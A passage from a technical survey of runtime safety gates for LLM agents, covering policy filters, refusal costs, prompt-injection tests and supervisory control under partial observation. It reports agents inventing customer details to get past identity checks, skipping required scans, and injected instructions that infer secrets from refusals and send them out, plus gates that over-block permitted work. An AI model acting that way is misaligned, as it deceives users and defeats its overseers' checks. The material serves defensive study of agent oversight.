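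The choice of translator made a large difference. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64 percent of the Operations tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5, but on only 34 percent with the weakest sets of rules. Other studies have also found translation difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes planning problems, not rules about the order of events, so the figure does not apply directly to MENTOR.

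A benchmark can also hide violations. In SOP-Bench, an agent has to look up a patient's insurance status and pass it to a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the correct stored answer whatever the agent entered, and the scorer did not check the inputs. Anand and colleagues found that 68 percent of unshielded Qwen3's "successful" runs in this domain contained a registration that contradicted the lookups, compared with none of its successful runs with the prompt shield.

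### Five other filters

AgentSpec's rules combine a trigger, a condition and a response. The rules can refer to earlier calls and their results, so they can block a software installation until a required check is complete. But AgentSpec does not specify what the agent should do next. In one of Anand and colleagues' travel tasks, it blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and 5 runs ended without a flight.

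Progent's rules apply only to the current call, so only the language model that rewrites them can take earlier events into account. The same call changed from blocked to allowed only once across all the Operations runs, although many tasks require such a change. The rewriting is also slow. With Llama 3.1, a call took 31 seconds under Progent, compared with 0.7 seconds under MENTOR's prompt shield.

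Agent-C intervenes while the model is writing a call. With an open-weight model, it can regenerate a single argument or tool name. With a closed model, it asks for the whole call again. It can also query the tools' own data, for example to confirm that a refund goes to the original payment method. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, every agent under Agent-C complied fully with the policies, largely because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the specification. The agents usually also completed more tasks. GPT-5's rate of completing tasks within the policy rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

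ContrAgent's contracts separate the agent's decisions from what its environment determines, such as tool results and permissions. This resembles the division into controllable and uncontrollable events, but ContrAgent uses it to assign responsibility for a failure, not to work out whether the environment could force one. On 280 customer-service tasks, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly declined from 32 to 98 percent, while success on permitted tasks hardly changed. Using a second language model as a judge was just as safe, but only 24 percent of permitted tasks succeeded.

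In recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Because the runs were already recorded, the test could not measure how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call, so no filter on tool calls could have caught them.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The filter's rules refer to past events, such as whether the agent has read an order before changing it. The paper proves that every call the filter admits satisfies the policy as formally defined. The filter treats missing or malformed evidence as an error and refuses the call. It also records a call before running it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while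 its outcome is still unknown.

How much LEANGUARD reduced task completion depended on the policy. On customer-service tasks, five Qwen models without a guard carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with LEANGUARD they carried out none. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, which is not statistically significant. On a second benchmark, LEANGUARD cut the success of direct prompt injections from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the agents in that test had no permission to write anything, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Telecom is the fairer test because its tasks rarely require writing. There, attack success fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and success on harmless tasks did not fall.

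Sankar and colleagues also tried a cautious form of correction. When a call is refused, a program searches for a similar call that keeps the user's intent, and proves that the policy allows it. The program found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran this search only on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received such a correction.

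| System | What it checks | Source of the rules | Does it anticipate uncontrollable outcomes? | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A tool call, with earlier calls and results | People or a language model write them | No | The same trace always gets the same verdict | Open-weight models complied 82% of the time on average, against 38% unguarded, in Kamath and colleagues' tests |
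| Progent | A tool call and its arguments | People or a language model write them, and a model may edit them during the run | No | Each call satisfies the rules in force at that moment | Qwen3's success changed by −3 to +4 points in Anand and colleagues' tests |
| Agent-C | A tool call as the model writes it, with the trace and the tools' data | People or a language model write them | No | The trace satisfies the specification after every call | GPT-5's compliance rose from 84% to 100% |
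| ContrAgent | An agent action, with its result attached later | People or a language model write them | Partly: it blocks once no continuation can satisfy a contract | No call runs if it visibly breaks a contract for good | Correct refusals rose from 32% to 98%, and success went from 91% to 90% |
| LEANGUARD | A tool call, with the history and current data | A language model drafts them and people correct them | No, apart from reserving calls whose outcome is unknown | A proof that every admitted call satisfies the policy | Forbidden calls fell from at least 33 to none |
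| MENTOR | A tool call, then its labeled outcome | Language models translate a manual, and a program computes the verdicts from a game | Yes, as moves of the environment | No call runs that the game or the solver marks as forbidden | All-five-runs success of Llama 3.1 on bank tasks rose from 0% to 76% |

Every guarantee in the table assumes that the rules are right, the filter receives correct information, and no call bypasses it. Shields that cannot observe every event need a different construction.

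### When a simple check is enough

Many rules can be enforced without solving a game. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks, covering customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. For 88 of those 93, very simple code was enough, such as checking that the user cancelling a ticket owns it. The other five required rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

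Hong and colleagues argue that research on agent safety has largely overlooked such checks and concentrated on training models to behave safely and on using other models to screen their actions. Stronger models commit fewer violations; in one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52 to 20 percent. But a company that must never cancel a flight someone has already taken needs to make the remaining violations impossible. Adding the checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks, and often increased it.

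Checking only the next call often works as well as a computed shield. If every beginning of an allowed trace is itself allowed and no uncontrollable event can break the rule, the least restrictive supervisor blocks the same calls as this check, namely those that would break the rule immediately. "Show no order details before the customer has logged in" is such a rule, since no tool result can violate it. A one-line check is enough to enforce it, and a reviewer can read that line far more easily than a translated manual.

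Counting requirements may understate how much order matters. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped on customer-service tasks, 411 came too early or lacked a required earlier step, although 164 of these broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own. Hong and colleagues also classify requirements to follow a fixed procedure as unenforceable by the simple means they considered. MENTOR can enforce a procedure if each step is a tool call, but not if a step happens in conversation.

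Both approaches need someone to state the rules first. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and 68 of them gave either no requirements or only vague goals, such as not doing anything unsafe. Five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five covered agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. A general coding agent with a command shell has no comparable manual that someone could turn into rules.

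A developer who has rules can start with a simple check for each one, then test whether uncontrollable events could still break the rule. A computed shield is worth the effort for rules that fail this test, and for rules that are harmless alone but can trap the agent when combined, like the two about the support ticket.

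## How refusals change what the agent does next

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event does not occur. A language-model agent instead receives the refusal as an error message and can then propose something else or repeat the same call. A computed supervisor keeps the system safe whatever the agent proposes, but each new proposal requires another model call, which takes time and costs money, and an agent that keeps proposing forbidden calls may never finish its task. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, refusals can also affect safety, because each one leads to new proposals that the judge may wrongly allow.

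### The cost of a retry

Gu and Zhu model a run as a loop of rounds. In each round, either an event occurs in the environment, such as the start of an incident, or the agent makes one proposal. Environment events cost nothing. A refused proposal costs 1 and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent proposes again from the same state. A permitted proposal takes effect and costs c, a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. The total cost is the number of refusals if c = 0 and the number of model calls if c = 1. The designer can also add a cost for unwelcome endings, such as handing the task to a human. The supervisor's intrusiveness is the expected total cost of a run.

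Computing it requires estimating how likely the agent is to propose each action. Gu and Zhu assume that these probabilities depend only on the current state, so a refusal does not change what the agent is likely to propose next. They call such an agent a stationary proposer.

Their simplest example has a starting point, a room and a goal. At the starting point, with probability a, the agent proposes to enter the room; otherwise it proposes to go straight to the goal. In the room, with probability b, it proposes a forbidden act; otherwise it proposes to go to the goal. The room is safe, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent in and refuses only the forbidden act. A stricter supervisor keeps the agent out of the room.

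Under the maximally permissive supervisor, the first call always succeeds. With probability a it leads into the room, and leaving the room takes 1/(1 − b) calls on average. Under the stricter supervisor, each call has a probability of 1 − a of reaching the goal. The expected numbers of calls are therefore

maximally permissive: 1 + a/(1 − b)

stricter: 1/(1 − a).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the maximally permissive supervisor needs 6 calls and the stricter one needs 2. If the designer counts only refusals, the figures are 4.5 and 1. The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls whenever b is greater than a. As b approaches 1, which can happen when an injected instruction keeps prompting the agent to try the forbidden act, the number of calls grows without limit under the maximally permissive supervisor but stays at 2 under the stricter one.

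In practice, the number of calls is limited, so the choice of supervisor affects how often tasks fail. With a limit of N calls, the agent runs out with probability abᴺ⁻¹ under the maximally permissive supervisor and aᴺ under the stricter one. For N = 10 and the same a and b, about 19 percent of runs fail under the permissive supervisor and 0.1 percent under the stricter one.

At any single state, no safe supervisor causes fewer refusals than the maximally permissive one. A stricter supervisor can reduce the number of calls only by keeping the agent away from states where it tends to propose forbidden actions.

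### When to refuse a safe action

Gu and Zhu's Theorem 2 turns this into a general rule. Let J(q) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state q under any safe nonblocking supervisor. Suppose the agent proposes an action that leads from q to q′ and that the maximally permissive supervisor would permit. Permitting it costs c now and J(q′) later. Refusing it costs 1 now and leaves the agent in q, with J(q) still to pay. The least intrusive supervisor permits the action exactly when

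c + J(q′) ≤ 1 + J(q).

In the example with c = 1, finishing takes 10 calls from the room and 2 from the starting point. Letting the agent in would therefore take 11 calls and refusing would take 3, so the supervisor refuses.

When both sides are equal, the rule permits the action, so it forbids an action only when doing so produces a saving. Suppose the agent could also list a directory at the starting point. Like a refusal, the listing takes one call and leaves the state unchanged, so the two sides are equal and the rule permits it. A real listing might help the agent choose its next step, but in the model it can't, because the proposal probabilities depend only on the state.

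A program can compute J in time polynomial in the number of states and the size of the other inputs. J depends on the estimated probabilities, but its safety does not, because the rule only removes permissions from a supervisor that is already safe. In an example from Gu and Zhu, the agent almost always enters the room (a = 0.99) and almost never proposes the forbidden act there (b = 0.01), but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99. The rule then keeps the agent out of the room, and the run takes 100 calls on average instead of 2. The run is still safe, and it still finishes with probability one if the agent really is stationary.

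### Putting the security scan first

The release agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose an injected "deploy now" makes it request the rollout too early, but only when the tests have run and the scan has not. The harness refuses each request because there is no approval yet, so nothing unsafe happens, but the refusals accumulate. If the scan has to run first, the agent never reaches the state where it makes these requests.

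Gu and Zhu work out when this order helps. While both checks are pending, their agent proposes each one with probability 0.425 and something useless with probability 0.15. After the scan, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. After the tests, it makes a premature request with probability h and proposes the scan with probability 1 − h.

Requiring the scan first means refusing the tests at the start. The agent then needs 1/0.425 proposals on average to complete its first check instead of 1/0.85, an increase of 20/17, or about 1.2. In return, the requirement helps in the half of runs that would have begun with the tests. There, the second check takes 1/0.85 proposals instead of 1/(1 − h). The requirement saves proposals overall when

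½ (1/(1 − h) − 20/17) > 20/17,

which simplifies to h > 43/60, or about 72 percent. The supervisor can enforce the order with one extra place in the Petri net, which the scan fills and the tests empty.

The table shows how many extra refusals premature requests cause on average.

| When the agent makes premature requests | h | Maximally permissive supervisor | Least intrusive supervisor | Saving |
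|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the tests only | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| After the tests only | 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 | 23.2 |
| After either check | 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |

In the last row, both orders lead to a state with the same problem, so the least intrusive supervisor allows either order. The probabilities are illustrative, not measured from a real model. The result also depends on how heavily the designer penalizes each ending. If the penalty for an aborted rollout is more than about 6.3 times the penalty for a refusal, the least intrusive supervisor also refuses *abort*, and the agent has to wait for the release to go live.

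### Why runs without a gate can mislead

A developer might test a planned gate on recorded runs of an agent that ran without one. A judge scores each recorded call, and the developer counts how many violations the gate would have missed and how many harmless calls it would have blocked. Ray proves that these counts can fail to predict how the gate performs in use, because blocking changes what the agent proposes later.

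The proof compares two agents that each make two proposals. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the score carries no information. The first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second proposal is harmless for both agents, so their recorded runs look alike. If the gate blocks it, agent A's second proposal is harmless, but agent B's is a violation with probability p.

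A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal from either agent. It can then allow A's second proposal but must also block B's. The expected number of harmless proposals it blocks is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, these are 0.9 and 1.4. A developer who has only unguarded runs and judge scores cannot determine which number to expect.

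If the developer does have a finite model of how the agent reacts to blocking, Ray's Theorem 3 shows how to compute the best trade-off between safety and blocked harmless calls. Let p now be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, w the cost of blocking a harmless one, and λ the price the developer puts on an unsafe run. The best gate blocks when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. If blocking makes the future worse, the gate should block less readily. Like Gu and Zhu's rule, this compares the costs that follow from each decision, but here the gate can make mistakes about safety.

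The best gate may also need a memory of what it has blocked. In a small model that Ray solves exactly, allowing the first proposal ends the run, while blocking it leads to a second one. The second proposal always gets the same low risk score, but it is a violation 60 percent of the time if the blocked first proposal had a high score and 2 percent if the first had a low score. If at most 5 percent of runs may be unsafe, the best gate with memory blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

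### The same attacks with and without a gate

Ray also used the AgentDojo benchmark to test gates on a running agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the tool outputs that an agent reads during banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. A judge model scored each proposed tool call, and the gate dropped any call that scored at or above a threshold. The agent faced the same 949 combinations of task and attack under each condition.

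| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, this gate cut task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The reduction in attacks with the larger judge was not statistically significant across all the tasks.

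Ray then reran the 389 combinations from the three areas where attacks could succeed and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, so this gate seemed to create nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented. Ray's explanation is that blocking one call can steer the agent into a different sequence of calls that the gate does not catch.

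Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behavior, but some of them may be due to chance. Without a gate, 45 attacks on the same 389 combinations succeeded in the first experiment and 38 in the second. Comparing two runs without a gate, pair by pair, would show how many outcomes change by chance.

In another case, a judge did well in static tests but did not make an effective gate. On recorded banking instructions, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge ranked a violation above a harmless instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the 3-billion-parameter judge. In the running agent, the strictest Gemma gate blocked 35 percent of banking calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9, while the smaller judge's gate blocked 91 percent of calls and stopped all 12 attacks. The gates used different thresholds,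 so these results do not show that the smaller judge is better.

### How agents react to refusals

Gu and Zhu acknowledge that the stationary proposer is a simplification, since an agent may adapt, repeat itself or give up. In the room example, the stricter supervisor's advantage shrinks if the agent never repeats a refused proposal. The stricter supervisor then needs 1.5 calls on average and the maximally permissive one 1.95, compared with 2 and 6 for the stationary proposer. The advantage reverses if the agent always repeats a refused proposal, because the agent then gets stuck in 50 percent of runs under the stricter supervisor and 45 percent under the maximally permissive one.

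In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer-service tasks. In 1,980 of the runs, the model proposing the actions also checked each one and explained every rejection. Of the 2,414 unbroken series of rejections, over 95 percent contained only one rejection, and 28 reached the limit of three. The agents always picked the most probable text, so they would have repeated the same proposal if the rejection had not been in their context. The rejections therefore usually changed what the agents proposed. In the 28 series that reached the limit, the checker gave the same reason all three times.

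An agent may still fail the task after taking an acceptable next step. Success rates after a rejection were low, but these agents usually failed even without one. Runs succeeded 21.3 percent of the time with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7 percent with only rejections, and 7.7 percent with both. The checked agents used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as unchecked ones, mostly to plan and check every action rather than to retry.

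After a third rejection, Sah and colleagues' harness ran the last proposal anyway, to keep the experiment moving. In a deployed system, this would remove the gate's control over the agent's actions, since the agent could get any call through by repeating it.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that blocked agents find other unsafe routes, but they rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it rests on one study. The most common violation also weakens that reading. Agents invented customer details to get past identity checks, often in runs without a checker, so blocking cannot be the only cause.

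An agent can drop a safeguard while looking for another way to finish a task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner, or it might call an upload tool without scanning the file. A refusal could also make the agent look for alternatives, so the gate has to cover every upload tool.

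How much a refusal changes an agent's behavior also depends on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused questions that had no answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 83.7 percent of these questions on average, up from 24.4 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. An instruction in the prompt raised their rate more, to 17.3 percent.

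Agents can also give up too soon. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied tool failures, including temporary ones where the agent should repeat the call. When the error was left in the tool's reply, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Since refusals and failures can look alike to a model, a harness should state clearly whether a retry could work.

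### Telling the agent why

Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of explaining refusals in LEANGUARD. One version of the filter returned only a notice that the call had not run. The other returned the violated rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With explanations, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent without explanations. The second-smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried each refused action 1.4 times on average, down from 1.9.

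The effect on whole tasks was less clear. Agents completed 68.9 percent of tasks without explanations and 70.9 percent with them, a difference that is not statistically significant. Four of the five models improved, but the largest model fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. The explanations probably did not cause most of that drop. The model solved 43 tasks only without explanations, and in 35 of those it received no refusals in the run with explanations, so it saw no explanations either.

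The placement of a message matters as well as its content. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and added a user message that restated the error and advised the model what to do. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another, it made no measurable difference. When they removed the failed call from the conversation instead, Llama models often stopped when they should have continued. These experiments covered failed tool calls, so the results may not apply to refusals by a gate.

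Explanations can also reveal information to an attacker. Gu and Zhu describe an injected instruction that makes the agent try a protected action, infer something from the refusal, and send what it inferred out through a permitted call. For example, if a harness refuses refunds to customers under a fraud investigation, a refusal can reveal that an investigation exists. Showing the agent the full list of permitted actions would reveal at once what an attacker otherwise has to learn one proposal at a time.

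Gu and Zhu therefore assume that the harness hides this list. Their cost calculations depend on this assumption too. An agent that knew the list could choose from it and would no longer make the refused proposals that the calculations predict. In the release agent, telling the model to run the scan first could prevent most of the refusals that the fixed order adds, although a hijacked model might ignore the advice.

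How much the harness should explain a refusal depends on the reason for it. If an approval is missing or a scan is unfinished, the agent usually knows the rule already, and a hint such as MENTOR's suggested next call reveals little. If the reason depends on confidential data, the harness can give the same unexplained refusal for several causes, so the agent cannot tell which one applies. A limit on repeated attempts then also limits how much an attacker can learn by trial and error.

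## Deciding without seeing every event

Every supervisor described so far observes all the events in the plant, but a harness often observes only some of them. A program that the agent started may read files without leaving a log entry, an incident may begin before anyone reports it, and a call that timed out may or may not have taken effect. Control theorists call this partial observation. It adds a second condition to the test for enforceable rules and can leave a designer with several safe supervisors and no best one.

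### What the supervisor can tell apart

Divide the events into observable ones, which the supervisor sees, and hidden ones, which it does not. The observation map P erases the hidden events from a trace:

- P(ε) = ε;
- P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable;
- P(sσ) = P(s) if σ is hidden.

If database reads are hidden and emails are observable, P maps both *email* and *read, email, read* to *email*. The supervisor has to decide from P(s) instead of the full trace s, so it makes the same decision after all traces with the same image under P. Each decision stays in force until the next observable event.

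A specification K is observable if it never requires different decisions after traces that look alike. Formally, take any two traces s and s′ in K̄ with P(s) = P(s′), and any controllable event σ. Then

if sσ ∈ K̄ and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ K̄.

If σ cannot happen after s′, permitting it there has no effect, so there is no conflict. The condition leaves out uncontrollable events, which the supervisor has to permit anyway. Tong and Cai credit the condition to Lin and Wonham.

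For a nonempty K within L(G), a supervisor with L(S/G) = K̄ exists if and only if K is controllable and observable. The proof extends the one for full observation.

Suppose such a supervisor exists. K is controllable for the same reason as before. To show that K is observable, take look-alike traces s and s′ in K̄ and a controllable event σ, with sσ in K̄ and s′σ in L(G). Since sσ occurs under supervision, the supervisor permits σ after observing P(s). It also observes P(s) after s′, so it permits σ there too. Since σ is possible after s′, s′σ occurs under supervision and is therefore in K̄.

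For the other direction, suppose K is controllable and observable, and let the supervisor permit, after observing w,

S(w) = Σᵤ ∪ { σ ∈ Σ_c : sσ ∈ K̄ for some s ∈ K̄ with P(s) = w }.

The supervisor permits a controllable event if at least one trace that fits the observation allows it. The induction on trace length then runs as before, with one new step. Suppose the supervisor permits σ after s′ only because another trace s, with the same observation, allows it. If σ can happen after s′, observability puts s′σ in K̄, so the permission does no harm.

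### Two safe supervisors and no best one

Suppose an agent can read a customer database through an unlogged connection and send outside email through a server that logs every message. The harness can cut the connection and block email, so both events are controllable, but *read* is hidden. The rule forbids email after a read. Nothing else limits the order or number of reads and emails.

This rule is controllable, since the plant has no uncontrollable events, but it is not observable. The empty trace and *read* look the same to the supervisor, yet the rule allows an email after the empty trace and forbids it after *read*.

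Two different supervisors would keep the agent safe. One cuts the connection and permits email, and the other blocks email and permits reads. Neither allows everything the other does, and permitting both events at once is unsafe because the agent could read the database and then send an email before the harness had any sign of the read. So there is no maximally permissive supervisor. With full observation, the union of two controllable specifications is also controllable, which guarantees that a maximally permissive one exists. Here the union contains *email* and *read* but not *read, email*, so it fails the observability test, as the rule does.

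The harness could also take an intermediate option, such as permitting exactly three emails while the connection is cut, then opening the connection and blocking email for good. Each number of emails gives a different safe supervisor, and any added permission would make that supervisor unsafe. The theory does not rank these supervisors, so the designer has to decide whether the job depends more on the database or on email.

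If the connection kept a log that the harness could check immediately, the best supervisor would permit both events until the first read and block email afterwards. The harness could permit more with the log than without it, even though the log itself doesn't prevent anything.

*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* attributes the problem to the test, which compares look-alike traces only within the specification being tested. The paper calls this "myopic". The specification that cuts the connection passes because it contains no reads to compare. Combining it with the other specification brings the reads back.

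### Normality

A stricter condition, normality, restores a unique best solution. A specification is normal if

K̄ = P⁻¹(P(K̄)) ∩ L(G),

where P⁻¹(P(K̄)) is the set of all traces that look like a member of K̄. In other words, K̄ already contains every possible trace that looks like one of its members. This property carries over to unions. If a possible trace looks like a member of the union, it looks like a member of one of the combined sets, and that set already contains it.

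Every specification therefore has a largest normal part, and *Characterizations and Effective Computation of Supremal Relatively Observable Sublanguages* (2016) notes that a program can compute it. A largest observable part may not exist, so researchers often use the largest normal part instead, as in *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2022).

The drawback is that a supervisor enforcing a normal specification can never disable a hidden event. If s is in K̄ and a hidden event u can follow it, then su looks like s, so su must also be in K̄. In the database example, a normal specification must include all reads. It cannot include any email, because *email* looks like *read, email*, which the rule forbids. The largest normal part therefore permits reads and blocks all email, which is a poor result if the agent's job is to answer customers.

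Requiring normality can also exclude a rule that is easy to enforce. Suppose the agent could delete records over the same unlogged connection, and the only rule is that it must not. Revoking its permission to delete enforces this rule exactly. But an unlogged deletion looks the same as no event, so any nonempty normal specification would have to allow it. The largest normal part of the rule is therefore empty.

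*Relative Observability* proposes a condition between the two. The designer fixes one comparison set C̄ that contains K̄ and applies the observability test to look-alike traces in all of C̄:

if sσ ∈ K̄, s′ ∈ C̄ and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ K̄.

(A similar requirement applies to finished runs.) Every candidate specification is now checked against the same comparisons, so if each one passes, their union does too. The result is largest when C̄ consists of the beginnings of the original rule's traces. For the deletion rule, this condition lets the supervisor revoke the permission. For the email rule, the result is again to block email, because *read* stays in the comparison set even when a candidate would cut the connection.

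### Gates that see what they can refuse

These complications disappear if every controllable event is observable. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) notes that observability and normality are then equivalent. The equivalence also requires K to be controllable. For example, if a hidden, uncontrollable event u can happen at the start and K contains only the empty trace, then K is trivially observable, because there is nothing to disable, but it is not normal, because u looks like the empty trace.

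Normality implies observability in any plant, so only the other direction needs a proof. Let K be nonempty, controllable and observable, and let s be a possible trace that looks like some member s′ of K̄. We prove that s is in K̄ by induction on the length of s. The empty trace is in K̄. Otherwise, s = tσ for some trace t and event σ.

- If σ is hidden, then t also looks like s′, and by induction t is in K̄. Hidden events are uncontrollable here, so controllability puts tσ in K̄.
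- If σ is observable, then s′ begins with some t′σ, where t′ looks like t. By induction t is in K̄. If σ is uncontrollable, controllability puts tσ in K̄. If σ is controllable, observability does so, because t′σ is in K̄.

Controllability and normality are both preserved under unions, so the rule has a largest part that a supervisor can enforce, and the supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive.

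A gate that holds each call before running it meets this condition almost automatically, because it must observe a call to hold it. Gu and Zhu's gate works this way. They also assume that the harness's model always matches the state of the running system, which is more than the condition requires. Their gate would still meet the condition if some outcomes were hidden, because outcomes are uncontrollable. It would also meet the condition if it could refuse to launch a script but could neither observe nor stop the script's later actions.

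Switches are the main exception, because a harness that turns off the network or cuts a connection blocks actions that it never sees. The database connection is such a switch, and a designer can repair it in two ways:

- Send all reads through a proxy that logs them. Reads are then observable, and the proxy can also refuse them individually.
- Make opening the connection a call that the gate can see and refuse, and treat reads over an open connection as uncontrollable. The best supervisor then permits email until the agent opens the connection.

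With the second repair, the agent chooses between email and the database during the run, at an event that the harness sees, so the designer no longer has to choose in advance.

Even when a unique best supervisor exists, it may be useless. Suppose the two-phase release agent's harness is not told about incidents. It still observes every event it can refuse, so the condition holds, but a freeze could be in force at any time. The best supervisor therefore never permits *publish*. Asking for the current status first does not help, because an incident could begin unobserved between the answer and the publication. The deployment service would have to check for a freeze itself, as part of publishing.

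The map P models only events that the harness misses completely, not events that it misclassifies or learns about late.

### Acting on a state estimate

A supervisor that cannot see the plant's state can keep track of the set of states that the plant could have reached by some trace matching the observation. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, calls this set the current-state estimate.

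Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, study supervisors that keep secrets from eavesdroppers, and they update the estimate in two steps. Let B be the current estimate, σ the event just observed and γ the supervisor's new decision. The first step moves every state in B along σ and drops the states where σ was impossible:

NX(B) = { δ(x, σ) : x ∈ B and δ(x, σ) is defined }.

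The second step adds every state the plant could reach from there through hidden events that γ permits. The supervisor then permits a controllable event only if the event is safe in every listed state where it can happen.

Take the database agent again, with the second repair. Opening and closing the connection are now visible calls. Reads are hidden and uncontrollable while the connection is open. After the agent disconnects, an audit can report whether it read anything. The harness can also reset the agent at any time, wiping its context and files, after which the agent may send email again. The plant has four states:

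- A: disconnected, no customer data held
- B: connected, no customer data held
- C: connected, customer data held
- D: disconnected, customer data held

Email is safe in A and B only.

| What the harness has seen | Possible states | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | Permitted |
| *connect* | B, C | Blocked |
| *connect, disconnect* | A, D | Blocked |
| *connect, disconnect, audit finds no read* | A | Permitted |
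| *connect, disconnect, audit finds a read* | D | Blocked |
| *connect, disconnect, audit finds a read, reset* | A | Permitted |
| *connect, reset* | B, C | Blocked |

In the second row, *connect* takes the plant from A to B, and a hidden read could then take it to C. In the last row, the reset wipes any data the agent held but leaves the connection open, so a new read could follow immediately. The agent should disconnect before the reset.

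Only five of the 15 nonempty sets of this plant's four states can occur as estimates, but in general the number of estimates can grow exponentially with the number of states. According to Yin, building a table of all estimates for a plant with n states takes time proportional to |Σ| · 2ⁿ in the worst case. The two-phase release agent has 32 states, which allow about 4.3 billion sets. Updating one estimate during a run takes only polynomial time.

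A designer can avoid the large table if every controllable event is observable and the rule concerns only safety. The designer can then run the safety removals on single states, as with full observation. At run time, the harness tracks the estimate and permits an event only if it leads from every state in the estimate to a remaining one. This is safe because no uncontrollable event, hidden or observed, leads out of the remaining states. It is also maximally permissive, because any other safe supervisor that reaches the same observation has the same estimate, since its decisions could not have affected the hidden events.

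The shortcut fails if the agent must also be able to finish. Suppose a hidden failover determines which of two servers is live, and the agent has to restart one server but never the live one. In each state, it is safe to restart the server that isn't live. But the harness has both states on its list, so it must refuse both restarts, and the agent is stuck. Computing on single states would not reveal this dead end.

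When the supervisor can disable hidden events, its decisions also affect what it can infer about what has happened. Cutting the unlogged connection rules out any further reads until the harness opens it again. Cui and colleagues model such choices as a game in which the supervisor picks a decision and the plant responds with an observation. Each position in the game combines a set of possible states with what the eavesdropper could have inferred.

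### Several overseers with partial views

Organizations often divide oversight between components. For example, a database gateway can see and block reads, while a separate mail gateway can see and block email. In the standard arrangement, a controllable event can happen only if every overseer that can block it permits it.

Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, name controllability and coobservability as the key conditions for a group of supervisors to achieve a specification. Coobservability means that whenever a possible controllable event would violate the specification, at least one supervisor that can block the event also has enough information to do so. That supervisor's observations must rule out every sequence of events after which the specification would allow the event.

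The email rule fails this condition because only the mail gateway can stop an email after a read, and only the database gateway observes the read. A single overseer that observes both reads and emails could enforce the rule exactly.

The gateways can still be safe if one of them always refuses, but there are again two ways to do this and neither is better. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) explains that coobservability does not carry over to unions, so a best solution generally does not exist. A stricter condition, conormality, guarantees one but limits the overseers' power to disable hidden events. The paper's own condition, relative coobservability, also guarantees a best solution, without this restriction.

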